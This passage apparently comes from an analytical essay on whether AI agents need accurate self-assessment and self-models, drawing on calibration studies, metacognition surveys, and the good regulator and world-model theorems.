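An agent's overconfidence can't stay constant across tasks, because no probability exceeds 100%. If the agent is overconfident enough, its estimates all end up close to 100% and the differences between them are lost. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of success before it started its coding tasks averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

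Correcting the threshold also requires records of past results. Cao and colleagues needed 100 problems with known answers to fit their rule. Running 100 projects like the shadow evaluations, at up to $3,000 of model use each, could cost $300,000, not including expert grading. Calibration may therefore matter more on open-ended tasks than the example suggests, because poor calibration is harder for anyone else to correct.

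What the agent ranks also matters. Cao and colleagues found that a model's ratings helped to separate the problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but barely differed between attempts at the same problem. The ratings were so unhelpful for picking the best attempt that they hid them from the step that made the final choice. A researcher choosing between five drafts of one paper needs to compare attempts at the same task, and those ratings couldn't provide that comparison.

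### Does self-assessment need a self-model?

An agent can judge its work well without having an accurate model of itself, though some people conclude that it needs both. For example, an agent could believe it is a human scientist and still judge its work as well as a good reviewer would. This mistake does no harm when the agent asks whether an experiment supports a conclusion, because the answer depends on the experiment.

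The false belief does cause trouble when the agent plans. The agent sets aside a week for reading that will take it an hour, and it expects to remember what it learned today even though the harness will clear its context overnight. Real agents make milder versions of this mistake. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-4o predicted that work would take them as long as it takes a person, but they finished it in seconds.

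To plan well, the agent needs accurate information about whoever will do the work, but it doesn't have to recognise that worker as itself. Given the note "the worker on this project reads a paper in seconds and forgets everything at midnight", it could draw up a realistic schedule even if it still believed it was the worker's human supervisor.

Suppose an agent finishes a patch, loses its context, and is later given the patch to review as someone else's work. If it finds a bug and fixes it, it has accurately assessed its own work without recognizing it as its own.

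Tsui's results suggest that the mistake about authorship could even be useful, since models recovered from errors more often when the errors appeared in the user's message than in their own replies. Tsui also found a pattern in the activations of two model families that distinguished the two cases. Shifting the activations along this pattern made the models correct more of their own errors. Because only the speaker label differed, Tsui attributes the effect to the model's role in the conversation and not to authorship, which means a model need not recognise its own work for the effect to occur.

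*Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies the idea by having the model review its output in a fresh session, as if the output had come from outside. The method is meant to avoid the blind spot, but the paper doesn't measure this directly. Kaddour and colleagues' small test of whether models favour their own patches was inconclusive, so removing the label may help less with real code than with inserted mistakes.

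An agent that reviews its own work as a stranger would is also at a disadvantage, because it doesn't know which mistakes the author tends to make. But a file on "the author of this patch" could list them. A self-model is a convenient way to store such facts, but these cases don't require one.

### The case for machine metacognition

Johnson and colleagues start from human wisdom. Analysis fails on some problems, for instance because the values at stake conflict, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unlike anything seen before. People then rely on rules of thumb and on stories about what might happen. These strategies need the right information, often give conflicting advice, and sometimes fail, so people need a second set of strategies to manage them.

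One example is a leading cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows most" lead her to different answers, and she can't use either rule to decide between them. She has to notice that her colleague knows this patient's history better than she does.

The most persuasive argument for self-assessment on open-ended tasks is that agents need it to choose between conflicting guidelines. The agent that gave up early on the TabPFN question had to choose between "drop what isn't working" and "don't give up too early". No one could have written a rule beforehand for when to follow each, because the choice depended on how well the agent had tested each approach, and the agent was in the best position to know that.

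Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI more robust in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. They also think appropriate self-models would help AI systems anticipate their own failures. But their article is a proposal based largely on human psychology, and they argue that metacognition would be useful without claiming that nothing could replace it. One of their open questions is where AI would not benefit from metacognition. Several of the designs they suggest, such as separate auditing modules and debates between independently trained agents, are external checks.

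The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work showing that a less accurate system can help people make better decisions than a more accurate one can, if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time. One system is right 80% of the time but reports the same confidence in every answer, so the doctor does best by always following it and gets 80% of decisions right. Another system is right only 75% of the time but reports low confidence in all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If the doctor handles just the low-confidence cases and still gets 70% of them right, 92.5% of the decisions are right.

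In the survey, Liu and colleagues also report a study in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging which answers were right. The tasks weren't open-ended, but the result suggests that better performance doesn't have to come with better self-assessment. In another study, prompting models to state their confidence made them easier to talk out of their beliefs.

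Some researchers quoted in the survey argue that an agent can't keep improving itself if people design its monitoring, because a fixed design won't suit new tasks. That would support the premise that nothing external can replace the agent's self-assessment. Liu and colleagues consider it unsettled how people and agents should divide the work, and they conclude that language models don't yet have robust metacognition. They also note that metacognition can operate without introspection or awareness, which weakens the inference that self-assessment requires a self-model.

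### The good regulator theorem

A mathematical proof could show that accurate self-assessment is necessary, which observations of failing agents can't do. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In that paper, a regulator is anything that responds to events to control an outcome, such as a control tower that responds to the positions of aircraft.

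Let *S* be the state of the system, *R* the regulator's response and *Z* the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*).

Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator gives only one response to each state, so its response is a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*). Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

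Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem uses a very weak sense of "model". A doorstop keeps a door open in any wind by doing the same thing every time, so the function *h* from the system's states to the regulator's is constant, and the doorstop counts as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection in general terms. The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because it rewards low entropy in the outcome, and a thermostat that held every room at exactly 40°C would count as perfect. The paper's title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, claims too much, since Conant and Ashby acknowledge in the text that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they are more complicated than necessary.

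*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Even if the theorem applied perfectly to language model agents, it would only require a model of *S*, which is defined as the rest of the system without the regulator. For an agent, *S* is what it controls, so the theorem would leave open whether the agent has any model of itself.

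Letting *S* be the agent's own draft would not close that gap, because the doorstop problem comes back. An agent that reliably improved its draft would have to respond to the draft's state, which resembles self-monitoring, but an agent that ran the same spelling check on every draft would satisfy the theorem.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a repaired version of the good regulator theorem. They show that whenever an agent can keep things within some acceptable range, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, which it updates as new input arrives. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem can apply even to a doorstop, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the agent. The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature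 steady. Even then, the model that the observer can attribute to the animal is a model of its environment.

### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can reach many different goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. Each action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. They also assume that for every goal of up to *n* parts, completed in order, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

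Under these conditions, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out every *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 50% and the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the error is at most 24 percentage points for goals with 11 parts, 7 points for goals with 101 parts and 2 points for goals with 1,001 parts. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

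The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent will press it ten times, and it can aim for either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. When *r* is 6, a perfect agent aims for "more than 6", which happens 65% of the time. When *r* is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which happens 62% of the time. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens on about seven presses in ten, without seeing the door. The agent couldn't have chosen well unless its behaviour contained that information.

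Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that only pursue goals one step ahead, whose behaviour need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with a single goal, such as AlphaZero, which in any case had the rules of chess built in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

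These results are not about self-assessment, but they can be stretched to cover it. Richens and colleagues describe a robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to weigh how likely its repair is to work. If "attempt the repair" counts as a single action, then *P* is the robot's own success rate. By the logic of the proof, a robot that chose well across enough goals of this kind would have to contain accurate information about its own abilities. This may be the best theoretical reason to expect very general agents to be able to assess themselves.

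The extension is limited because the theorem covers only goals with an exact definition of success, which open-ended tasks lack. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they can't conclude that the agent uses it to plan, or what the agent knows. A robot could choose correctly between the repair and the engineer every time and still be unable to report its chance of success. It also wouldn't have to represent the success rate as its own, since the same choices would be right if the rate described a machine it was operating.
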